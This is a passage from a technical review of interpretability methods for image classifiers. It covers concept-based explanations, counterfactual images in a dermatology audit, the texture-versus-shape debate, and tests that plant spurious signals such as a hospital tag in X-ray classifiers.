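These are good scores for the components, but they don't test the names. If someone shuffled the 25 phrases after the fitting, so that "whiskers" became "green eyes", every number in the table would stay the same.

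To test whether language matters, Akash and colleagues removed the anchor and let the method learn the amounts too. The reconstructed activations still led to the same labels, and insertion fell only to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language determines which directions the method finds. The fixed maps clearly make a difference, but without them the amounts are neither fixed nor derived from language, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. Fixing the amounts to maps for unrelated phrases, such as parts of a ship for the class "cat", would separate the two effects. Language isn't necessary for a high deletion score, since FACE scored higher without it.

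Akash and colleagues also claim that the classifier's own activations, not CLIP, determine which concepts remain. Their evidence is that the concept scores are fairly even across phrases at first and spread out after the fitting. But the fitting also moves the amounts away from the maps that gave them their names. In step 4, the amount of "pointy ears" can become whatever helps to rebuild the activations, whether or not the picture shows ears. The paper's examples suggest that some names are right, since "maple neck" falls on the neck of the instrument in several pictures of electric guitars. Measuring precision and recall on new pictures with annotated parts would show how many names are right.

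The results are less encouraging for a network that classifies skin lesions, where the named concepts mostly fell on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, and the deletion score was only 0.418. In a vision transformer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded", which isn't a visible property, marked the rock and water around a crocodile. Akash and colleagues report both as limitations. On photographs of the retina, the deletion score was 0.954, well above the next-best method's 0.863, but this again measures the components and not their clinical names.

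The fixed vocabulary can also make a wrong explanation look right. The language model proposes phrases from the class name, without seeing how the classifier behaves, so it would probably not suggest a watermark for "safe" or darkness for "jack-o'-lantern". But LAD has to rebuild all the activations from its 25 components. If the classifier relies on the watermark, the activations the watermark causes will tend to end up in components with other names, perhaps "metal door". Deleting "metal door" would then lower the score for "safe", which would seem to confirm that the classifier relies on metal doors.

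For each picture, LAD lists the named concepts with a percentage, which Akash and colleagues present as the concepts the model used. The percentage for concept $k$ is

$$\hat{c}_k = \frac{\|\hat{S}_k\|\,\|W_k\|}{\sum_j \|\hat{S}_j\|\,\|W_j\|}$$

where $\hat{S}_k$ holds its amounts across the picture and $W_k$ is its component. The formula contains nothing about the class. In the earlier factorisation example, a picture contained the components (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) in amounts of 2 and 1. Both have the same length, so their percentages would be 67% and 33%. But the first contributed 3.0 to the logit and the second contributed nothing. A reader would credit a third of the decision to a concept that had no effect on it.

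### Comparing components with human labels

Klotz and colleagues tested how well SAE entries match concepts that people have annotated. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 entries on activations from CLIP and DINOv2. They used two annotated image collections, one of birds labeled with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and one of everyday scenes labeled with 80 kinds of object. They counted an entry as active on a picture if its value was above zero, and measured the match with the F1 score.

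Since an SAE may split a concept over several entries, the researchers also matched each label to a small group of entries. The program picks the entry that best fits the label, sets aside the pictures it covers, and looks for the entry that best fits the rest. It stops when adding another entry no longer improves the group's F1 score. Groups of up to three entries consistently matched the labels better than single entries. A larger dictionary will match more labels by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. On the bird images, all the SAEs trained on CLIP activations scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations, so the activations contained more information about the attributes than the entries isolated.

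A good match can still come from things that occur together, as with tennis and balls. Klotz and colleagues therefore had an image generator change one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, or remove one kind of object from a scene. After checking, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score for these edits is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

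A group of entries has the value 1 if any of its entries is active and 0 otherwise. $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in this value for the group matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the group matched to the removed one. If the "spotted" group switches on in six of ten edits from solid to spotted, and the "solid" group switches off in five, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2. For the scenes, where the edits only remove objects, the maximum is 1.

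This score dropped to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, as it should. The established MonoSemanticity score, which is based on how similar the pictures that activate an entry are, barely distinguished trained SAEs from either. A high MonoSemanticity score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found meaningful concepts.

The SAE that best matched the labels was sometimes not the one that responded best to the edits. For one common type of SAE trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For the scenes, most types also responded less well to edits at the largest sizes, although they matched the labels better. Some entries in a large dictionary apparently coincide with a label in the collection without tracking the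 attribute itself, much like the probe that detected stripes by reading the grass signal. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

They also checked how often groups of entries switched on or off when matched to attributes that the edit was not meant to change. This happened in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers consider these rates low, but one in five is enough to make a single edit unreliable. Flawed edits may explain some of these switches, since the researchers rejected 10.7% of the 150 bird pairs they rechecked after the pairs had passed an automatic filter.

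Errors in the labels can also make a good component look bad. Some birds that activated the entries for a striped breast had visibly striped breasts but lacked the label. The entries matched to "orange upperparts" responded strongly to birds with orange underparts, so "orange" would have been a better name. The study didn't examine any classifier's decisions, so it tests whether the names fit the components but not whether a classifier uses them.

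### Predicting activations from a name

Without annotations, one can test a name by using it to predict how strongly a component will respond to new pictures. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, automated this test for SAEs. They divided each picture into a 4 by 4 grid, and a captioning model described the texture, shapes and colours in each square. A language model received the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated an entry, and proposed a name. It then received the name and the captions of ten other pictures, five strongly activating and five random, and predicted the entry's activation in each square. The entry's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

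Across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision network and dataset, the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Yet every SAE preserved at least 89% of the variance in the activations it was trained on. Accurate reconstruction therefore didn't ensure that people could use the entries' names to predict their behaviour.

The captions did matter, since shuffling them in one combination lowered the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01. Chiaburu and colleagues also gave both tasks to 16 participants for two entries, which most people recognised as branches and water. The participants' average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.62 across 14 pictures, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, so it's uncertain how closely the automatic score follows human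 judgement.

An entry can be meaningful and still score low, because a caption of one small square may leave out the relevant detail, or the language model may choose a poor name or predict badly from a good one. The test pictures were either among the entry's strongest or random, so a high score doesn't show that the name works for moderate activations. The reference photographs that Zimmermann and colleagues studied have the same limitation.

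### Names built into the classifier

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts from the start, because its designers train it to predict them before it predicts the class. Its first part, $g$, turns a picture $x$ into a list of concept scores, and its second part, $f$, sees only those scores:

$$\hat{c} = g(x) \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

For a bird, the list might include scores for a brown crown and pointed wings. If the model misses the brown crown, a birdwatcher can set that score to 1 and let $f$ recalculate the species. To make the same correction in an ordinary network, the birdwatcher would first have to find the direction in its activations that represents a brown crown.

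*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) describes four such models trained on 200 bird species and 112 concepts. Their concept predictions were 94.9% to 96.9% accurate, and their species predictions 75.4% to 78.8%. Because $f$ was a single linear layer, the researchers could calculate each concept score's exact share of the species score. For a Baltimore oriole, 38 concepts contributed to one model's score, and the three largest shares were 6.04% for white upperparts, 5.83% for yellow as the main colour and 5.39% for a multicoloured tail. These are shares of the classifier's score, unlike LAD's percentages.

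However, they are shares for the concept scores, and a score may carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model must tell zebras from tigers and has one concept, "striped". Both animals are striped, so the concept alone can't separate them. But $g$ could output 0.9 for zebras and 0.7 for tigers, and $f$ could output "zebra" whenever the score is above 0.8. The rounded scores would predict stripes perfectly, while the exact scores would also encode the species.

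Leakage makes it unreliable to correct scores by hand. Suppose a user sees a tiger with a "striped" score of 0.7 and sets it to 1 because the animal certainly has stripes. The model's answer changes from "tiger" to "zebra", even though the correction was right, because the score had a second meaning that the user didn't know about.

The training method affects how easily this can happen. In joint training, $g$ and $f$ learn together, so the training objective directly rewards $g$ for encoding extra useful information about the species in its scores. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, without that reward, but $f$ can still learn to use any such information that the scores happen to contain. In independent training, $f$ learns from the annotated values, which are only 0 or 1, so it cannot learn a code in the decimals.

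Independent training still doesn't ensure that $g$ detects the named property. Furby and colleagues used bird labels that were assigned to each species rather than each picture, so male and female mallards had the same list of concepts even though they look quite different. A network could therefore recognise the species from any part of the bird and reproduce its list, including properties that aren't visible in the photograph.

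The researchers used LRP to trace the concept scores back to the pictures, and the result fits this suspicion. Relevance generally covered the whole bird, and the eyes often stood out. For one photograph of a wren, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" were similar. The brightest point in a map was on average about 100 pixels from the named part, in pictures 299 pixels wide. With Integrated Gradients, the distance was about a third larger.

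As discussed earlier, heat maps can't establish what the network detected in those places. Inferring the colour of a hidden crown from the rest of the bird might also be legitimate. But then "brown crown" would mean "probably belongs to a species with a brown crown", and painting the crown red in the picture might not change the score. Furby and colleagues suggest removing concepts from pictures as a future test.

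### Bottlenecks without hand labels

Annotating 112 concepts for every species is expensive. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) describes several more recent models that avoid it. Label-free bottlenecks (2023) replace human labels with vision-language models such as CLIP. VLG-CBM (2024) adds evidence about where concepts appear in the picture. Caption bottleneck models (2026) describe the picture in free text and then classify the text.

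Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, apply the idea to CLIP, which can classify pictures into categories it has no specific training for. CLIP turns the picture and each class name into vectors, $v$ and $t_k$, and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Their method, EZPC, compares both vectors with a set of concept directions $a_j$ and adds up the products:

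$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j (v \cdot a_j)(t_k \cdot a_j)$$

Each term is one concept's contribution. The "feathers" term is large if both the picture and the class name lie far along the "feathers" direction. The directions start as CLIP's own vectors for phrases such as "has feathers". Training then balances keeping each direction close to its original phrase vector against keeping the predictions close to CLIP's.

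The contributions add up to EZPC's score exactly, so Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction. But the contributions would add up to the score whatever the directions were called. Suppose there are two concepts and both the picture and the class have the values (1, 1). Each concept contributes 1, for a total of 2. If we rotate the two directions by 45 degrees, the values become $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ for both, and the contributions become 2 and 0. The total is still 2, and a rotation preserves the total for every picture and class. We therefore can't tell from the predictions which division is right. Only the requirement that the directions stay close to the phrases connects the contributions to their names.

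In the experiments, putting more weight on matching CLIP's predictions weakened this tie. With a moderate weight, EZPC was right on 69.9% of pictures from the ImageNet classes used in training, compared with 70.6% for CLIP. With ten times that weight, EZPC's accuracy rose to 70.7%. At 100 times, unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations, although the explanations still added up to EZPC's score. EZPC also substitutes its own calculation for CLIP's, so where the two disagree, an exact account of EZPC's score doesn't explain CLIP's answer. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, EZPC's accuracy was about five percentage points lower than CLIP's.

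### Convincing names and correct ones

Bottleneck models use different vocabularies, which makes their explanations hard to compare. In August 2026, Karadag and colleagues published CBX-Bench, a benchmark that compares how useful people find the explanations. They used three bottleneck models and 100 pictures from each of three datasets, which cover birds, objects and scenes. People saw a picture, its true class, and two models' predictions with the five concepts that contributed most to each. They then chose the more useful explanation or declared a tie. Three people judged each of the 900 comparisons, and all three agreed in only 31.4%.

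To avoid needing people for every new model, Karadag and colleagues use five AI models that accept both pictures and text. Each rates an explanation from 1 to 9, and the sum $s$ gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$q = \frac{s - 5}{40}$$

Five ratings of 6 would give (30 − 5)/40 = 0.625. When people had a clear preference, the scores matched it 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. This rose to 83.3% when people were unanimous. With ties included, the scores matched people's judgments 56.9% of the time, compared with about 35% for chance.

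CBX-Bench is thus a reasonable, if rough, substitute for asking people which explanation they prefer. But neither the people nor the AI models can observe what the classifier did. They see only the names and relative weights, and nobody changes the picture or a concept score to test whether the output changes accordingly. The instructions to the AI models include a criterion called "Concept Faithfulness", but its wording, "Do weights reflect plausible discriminative importance?", is about plausibility. Two classifiers that display the same five names with the same weights will get the same rating, even if the "striped" score responds to stripes in one and to grass in the other.

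The ratings can also penalise an accurate explanation. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, "snow" is the correct answer, but a judge looking for concepts relevant to wolves would probably prefer "pointed ears" and "grey fur". Replacing "snow" with those incorrect names would improve the score. The Turing test proposed by Pazzani's team has the same weakness.

The display rescales the weights of the top five concepts to add up to 100%, so a judge would see them as the whole explanation. For the Baltimore oriole, the top three concepts made up 17.26% of the species score and the next two can't have exceeded 5.39% each, so the five together accounted for at most 28%.

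Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a high rank doesn't prove an explanation is fully faithful. Of the five models they compared on the 100 ImageNet classes, V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy, 84.1%, and the lowest explanation score, 0.37. The score could be low because the model's concepts have the wrong names, or because the names are right but the model classifies well using concepts that people find strange.

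## What can be learned by changing the image instead of opening the network?

Suppose a phone app labels a photograph of a mole "malignant". To test whether the app relies on dark pigment, someone could redraw the photograph with a paler mole and run it through the app again, without searching the network for a unit or direction that represents pigment. If the label changes to "benign", and a dermatologist who compares the two pictures says that the pigment is lighter and nothing else has changed, then the app relies on dark pigment, at least for this mole. The dermatologist names the feature, and the changed label shows that the classifier uses it.

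Researchers call the altered picture a counterfactual image. If the classifier's threshold is 0.5, the new picture should score on the other side of 0.5, stay as close as possible to the original, and look like a real photograph. A photograph of a different, benign mole crosses the threshold and looks real, but it differs from the original in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. An adversarial image crosses the threshold and stays close to the original, but the added noise is barely visible, so an expert can't name a feature that changed.

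### Changing one attribute at a time

*Explaining in Style* (2021), by researchers at Google, describes StylEx, a system that learns to generate counterfactual images for a particular classifier. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish real photographs from images made by a second network, the generator, which learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. StyleGAN2 generates each image from a list of numbers called style coordinates, and a single coordinate often controls a single visible property.

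An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns without the classifier, so it may never learn to draw the details that the classifier uses. StylEx brings the classifier into the training:

1. An encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $w$.
2. The system joins $w$ to the classifier's output for the photograph, $C(x)$, and converts the result into style coordinates.
3. The generator draws a new picture $x'$ from these coordinates.
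4. Training penalises the generator if the discriminator recognises $x'$ as generated, if $x'$ differs from $x$, or if the classifier's output differs between the two.

The last penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the classifier gives both pictures the same probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \sum_k C_k(x') \log \frac{C_k(x')}{C_k(x)}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a retina a 90% probability of disease, and the generator redraws it without a few tiny lesions, which lowers the probability to 10%. Few pixels have changed, so the penalty for differing from $x$ is small. But the classifier penalty is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76, which pushes the generator to restore the lesions.

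A program called AttFind then searches for coordinates that affect the classifier. To find out what would make dogs look more like cats, it starts with pictures the classifier labels "dog". It moves each coordinate up and down, redraws the picture, and records the change in the cat logit. It selects the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the pictures in which that effect was large, and repeats the search on the rest.

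Suppose there are ten dog pictures, and an effect above 1.5 counts as large. Coordinate A raises the cat logit by 2 in six pictures, B raises it by 1.8 in the same six, and C raises it by 2 in the other four. The average effects over all ten pictures are 1.2, 1.08 and 0.8, so AttFind selects A and sets aside the six pictures A affects. Only C affects the remaining four, so AttFind selects C and stops. The resulting list is short and has little repetition, but it omits B, which affects the classifier almost as strongly as A.

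The researchers tested whether changing up to ten of the selected attributes could change the classifier's label. They also ran the search on a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Labels changed, generator trained without the classifier | Labels changed, StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
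| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

Including the classifier in the generator's training was barely necessary for faces but essential for retinas, because without it the generator produced only retinas that the classifier labelled "healthy". Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 attributes to change 94% of the labels.

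The top attributes for cats and dogs included pointed or drooping ears, the shape of the eyes, and whether the mouth was open. Whether the mouth is open does not determine if an animal is a cat or a dog. The researchers stress that an edited picture shows what changes the classifier's output, which may reflect a bias in its training, rather than what changes the true label.

They also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw an attribute change in two short animations and had to pick out the same attribute from two more. They chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 65% to 91% for attributes selected by an earlier method. Other participants described each change in one to four words. For every attribute but one, all the descriptions shared a word, and everyone wrote "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier.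 This second test covered only faces, cats and dogs, which people can describe without special knowledge. For leaves and retinas, the researchers themselves matched the attributes to known signs of disease.

### An audit by dermatologists

Alex DeGrave and colleagues had specialists name the concepts in an audit of five skin-cancer classifiers, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2023). An earlier preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes the methods. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), states some of the conclusions more cautiously.

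One classifier, DeepDerm, is a reproduction of a well-known academic system whose developers had compared it with dermatologists. ModelDerm is also academic, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is based on the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition but uses three networks instead of 90.

Training a generator uses the classifier's gradients, so the team needed the networks themselves, though it didn't need to interpret any activations. The researchers unpacked the apps' installation files and rebuilt the networks in software that can compute gradients. Developers of several other systems declined to share their networks.

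The team used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. All of them showed either melanomas or harmless lesions that look similar. For each classifier and each type of image, the researchers trained a generator $G$, ten in all. They divided the classifier's scores into ten equal ranges, numbered 0 to 9. Given a picture $x$ and a target range $c$, the generator should draw a realistic picture that satisfies

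$$f(G(x, c)) \approx \frac{c}{10} + 0.05 \qquad\qquad G(G(x, c), c_x) \approx x$$

where $c_x$ is the range of the original picture's score. With $c = 9$, for example, the new picture should score about 0.95. The second condition requires the generator to recover the original approximately when it changes the score back, which discourages it from drawing a completely different lesion.

DeGrave and colleagues adapted this technique from an earlier one, in which the discriminator compared pictures generated to get a high score with real pictures that had a high score. The generator could fool that discriminator by copying anything the real high-scoring pictures had in common. If many of them happened to contain a ruler, the generator might draw rulers even if rulers had no effect on the classifier's score. In the adapted version, the discriminator compares generated pictures with real pictures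 of every score, so copying what high-scoring pictures have in common no longer helps the generator fool it.

For each classifier, the generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each original. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other, not with the original, so any change the generator makes to every picture should cancel out. The team discarded versions that got the wrong label or had visible flaws, and kept an original only if its versions passed for all five classifiers. They used the 92 clinical photographs that passed and 100 dermoscopic images, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

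Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, worked through the pairs in random order without knowing which version was meant to look malignant. For each pair, they said which picture looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the team grouped their phrases into a list of attributes that the dermatologists could then choose from or add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take one person about 24 hours.

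| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Blue or white veil over the lesion | More malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
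| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Not in established guidelines |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones | No established use |
| Pinker surrounding skin, often across the whole picture | Depends on the classifier | No established use |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in clinical photographs | No established use |

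For every classifier and both types of image, the dermatologists noted a darker lesion in most pairs, more often than any other difference. Differences in the surrounding skin were less consistent across classifiers. A feature missing from the guidelines isn't necessarily a shortcut. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, and DeGrave cites later research that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles. There is no similar reason to rely on a pink tint that comes from the lighting or the camera.

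The dermatologists usually agreed with the classifiers about which version of an image looked more malignant. But they agreed with ModelDerm less often than chance would predict on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. In one case ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the version it would have called malignant had less hair and a redder, paler lesion, although dermatologists wouldn't normally find a lesion more suspicious for being paler. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists best, but other classifiers were more accurate, so closer agreement with experts doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

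DeGrave and colleagues checked the effect of the pink tint without a generator by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula and recording how the scores changed. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's scores towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, which matched the generated pairs. The dermatologists had noted a difference in pinkness most often in SIIM-ISIC's pairs (42%), but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, lowering its score by 0.17 on average. How often experts notice a feature is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the classifier responds to it.

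The team could not check most of the other features this way because no existing tool could add, for example, an atypical pigment network without changing something else, so the evidence for those features depends on the generator.

### What the generator can get wrong

A generated pair usually differs in several ways, and the label shows only their combined effect. If a generator always makes a lesion both darker and more colourful, the dermatologists will record both changes, even if the classifier ignores the number of colours. The new discriminator removes one reason for the generator to draw irrelevant differences, but features that occur together in real photographs may still change together in generated ones. DeGrave's argument that the discriminator lets us infer that every recorded difference matters to the classifier therefore seems too strong.

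The preprint acknowledges this problem for skin tone. Malignant versions, especially those for SIIM-ISIC, often had darker skin all over. The classifier may respond to dark skin or to dim lighting, and the pairs don't show which. Either would be worrying, since earlier research had found that such classifiers do worse on dark skin, but each would need a different fix. When the researchers changed the brightness directly, the results varied considerably with the method.

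StylEx reduces the problem by changing one coordinate at a time, but one coordinate can still control two properties. The naming test would probably miss this because people were asked to name only the most prominent change. If a coordinate added glasses and also slightly deepened the wrinkles, everyone could write "glasses" while the classifier responded to the wrinkles. Pasting glasses onto the face and changing nothing else could show whether the classifier responds to the glasses.

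A generator may also be unable to draw the feature that matters, as happened with the retinas. DeGrave notes that his generators resemble a design that struggles with large changes in geometry, so they may rarely change the size of a lesion, which dermatologists do consider. The absence of size from the list of common differences is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers ignore it. Features that rarely appear in the images, such as surgical stitches, pose the same problem. And an expert may fail to notice or describe a change that the generator did draw.

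The generated pictures may still look unlike real ones, in which case the classifier's response to them would be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. DeGrave's team relied on dermatologists to reject pictures with visible flaws, but specialists vary in how well they spot generated images. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists judged one generated and three real images of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches of skin. Trainees spotted the generated image more often than senior specialists did. In *Finetuning of GLIDE stable diffusion model for AI-based text-conditional image synthesis*, a dermatologist distinguished generated dermoscopic images from real ones with 96% accuracy. The first study used only one generated image, the second used only one dermatologist, and neither examined counterfactual pairs, so we can't infer from them how reliable the audit's screening was.

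Even an image that looks real to every dermatologist may be abnormal for the classifier. The generator learns from the classifier's gradients, which adversarial attacks also use. It could therefore add a faint pattern that changes the label, alongside a visible change that people mistake for the cause. The discriminator makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. The colour experiment makes a hidden pattern an unlikely explanation for the pink tint's effect, because the researchers applied the same formula to every image without using the classifier.

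Some newer medical work uses one model as both generator and classifier. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025), a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, reconstructs a picture under each possible diagnosis and chooses the diagnosis with the smallest error. It can then redraw the picture under a different diagnosis. Redrawing a melanoma as healthy changed the lesion's colour and intensity, and redrawing a chest X-ray with fluid around the lungs as healthy weakened the signs of disease in both lungs. Because the generator and classifier are the same model, the generator can't miss features that the classifier detects, but this only helps with classifiers built this way. A change in "colour and intensity" is also much less specific than what the dermatologists recorded in the audit.

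*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) turns "healthy" images into "diseased" ones using only the classifier under study. This approach too avoids a generator's blind spots, but it lacks a separate model that has learned what real images look like. The paper leaves to future work whether clinicians find the images useful for checking a model.

### Texture against shape

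A researcher who decides in advance which feature to change can use a fixed procedure instead of the trained generator and the expert. The dispute over whether image classifiers rely on texture or shape is based on such edits.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks on pictures with some information removed. Four convolutional networks recognised greyscale pictures as well as people did, but they did much worse on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. The networks had never trained on such pictures, so unfamiliarity could have caused the errors. The researchers therefore made pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. For example, they used a style-transfer program to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures in 16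 categories, using only objects and textures that all four networks had recognised when shown separately.

A ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant". Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture across all the pictures, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of the ResNet-50's and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other networks. These figures exclude wrong answers, even though a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

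Geirhos's team also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which a program had replaced each picture's texture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer helped predict the label, and the share of the network's answers that matched shape rather than texture rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture therefore doesn't force a network to prefer texture.

Burgert and colleagues raise two objections to the conflict pictures besides the mixed cues. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture received more evidence for the texture. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

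In their own experiments, Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time. The ResNet50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from the 6 by 6 shuffle than from reduced texture. It kept 83.2% of its accuracy under a coarser 3 by 3 shuffle, which breaks up the overall outline but leaves larger parts intact. They also suppressed two kinds of information at once in several collections of ordinary photographs. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and almost failed with only colour. The researchers conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape.

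The two designs can give opposite results for the same network. Suppose a network gives a class 2 points if it detects the class's texture and 1 point if it detects its shape. A cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for "elephant" and 1 for "cat", so texture wins every conflict. Now suppose cats and dogs have the same fur texture, and we test the network on ordinary cats. If we remove the texture, "cat" still wins by 1 point to 0. If we remove the shape, "cat" and "dog" tie at 2 points each, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Suppression therefore suggests that the network relies on shape, while the conflict test suggests that it relies on texture. Both results are correct, because the conflict test measures which cue outweighs the other and suppression measures which cue the network can do without.

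Burgert's results therefore don't refute the finding that texture outweighs shape in conflict pictures, although the objections to those pictures might. The results do count against the idea that networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture, but how strongly depends on what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that texture matters more than *global* shape, and for the basic ResNet50, reducing texture did slightly more damage than the 3 by 3 shuffle. They also let a texture contain small shapes, so a picture filled with bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as shape, so some of what they call local shape may be what Geirhos and colleagues call texture. A narrower edit, such as smoothing only the wrinkles in an elephant's skin, would show whether the network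 uses the wrinkles without having to settle whether they are texture or shape.

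## Do the methods reveal a feature that was planted in the classifier?

The argument over texture is hard to settle partly because there is no known right answer to check an explanation against. An ordinary classifier relies on whatever features it happened to learn in training, so a plausible explanation can be wrong without anyone finding out. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a feature. They make a classifier rely on a feature they chose, confirm that it does, and then check whether an explanation method finds it.

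The captions and black borders in earlier experiments were also planted, but the participants knew what to look for, whereas someone auditing a classifier usually doesn't.

### Planting a tag in an X-ray classifier

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Without her knowledge, the network relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its X-rays. They ask whether an explanation method would alert her.

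They planted three signals: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Their classifiers worked on hand X-rays, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. The hand classifier estimated the patient's age group. To plant the tag in it, they pasted the tag onto the training X-rays of all children before puberty and then trained a network as usual.

A network may ignore a signal that predicts the label, as Goyal and colleagues found with colour. Adebayo's team therefore took pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured how many moved to the class $j$ in which they had planted it:

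$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older patients makes the network label 90 of them "before puberty", the score is 0.9. The team called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score comes from changing the picture, so it measures the network's reliance on a signal directly, without using any of the explanation methods under test.

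### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

The team tested four kinds of saliency map, TCAV, and influence functions, which rank the training pictures by how much each affected a given prediction. They scored each saliency map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the planted signal. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for the tag with two of the four kinds of map.

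| Maps compared | Hands, gradient | Hands, Guided Backpropagation | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged pictures, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged pictures, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal network, both on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

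The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they also highlight it when the network ignores it. For dogs, the gradient maps of the normal network were slightly closer to the ideal map than those of the spurious network. So someone who suspects that the network relies on a tag learns little from seeing it highlighted. She could test this better without a map, by adding the tag to other pictures and checking whether the network's labels change.

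The third row represents the engineer who has no tagged pictures. No map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so she could notice a problem only if the spurious network's maps looked odd in some other way. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. That seems right, although the similarity scores support it less clearly than this argument does. Guided Backpropagation's maps were fairly similar for the two networks, but the gradient maps were not. The engineer still couldn't use that difference, because she has no normal network for comparison. Binder and colleagues also pointed out that gradient maps are noisy, which lowers the similarity score whatever the network relies on.

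All four kinds of map did badly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew the blur was there. One likely reason is that the blur covers the same region as everything else in the background.

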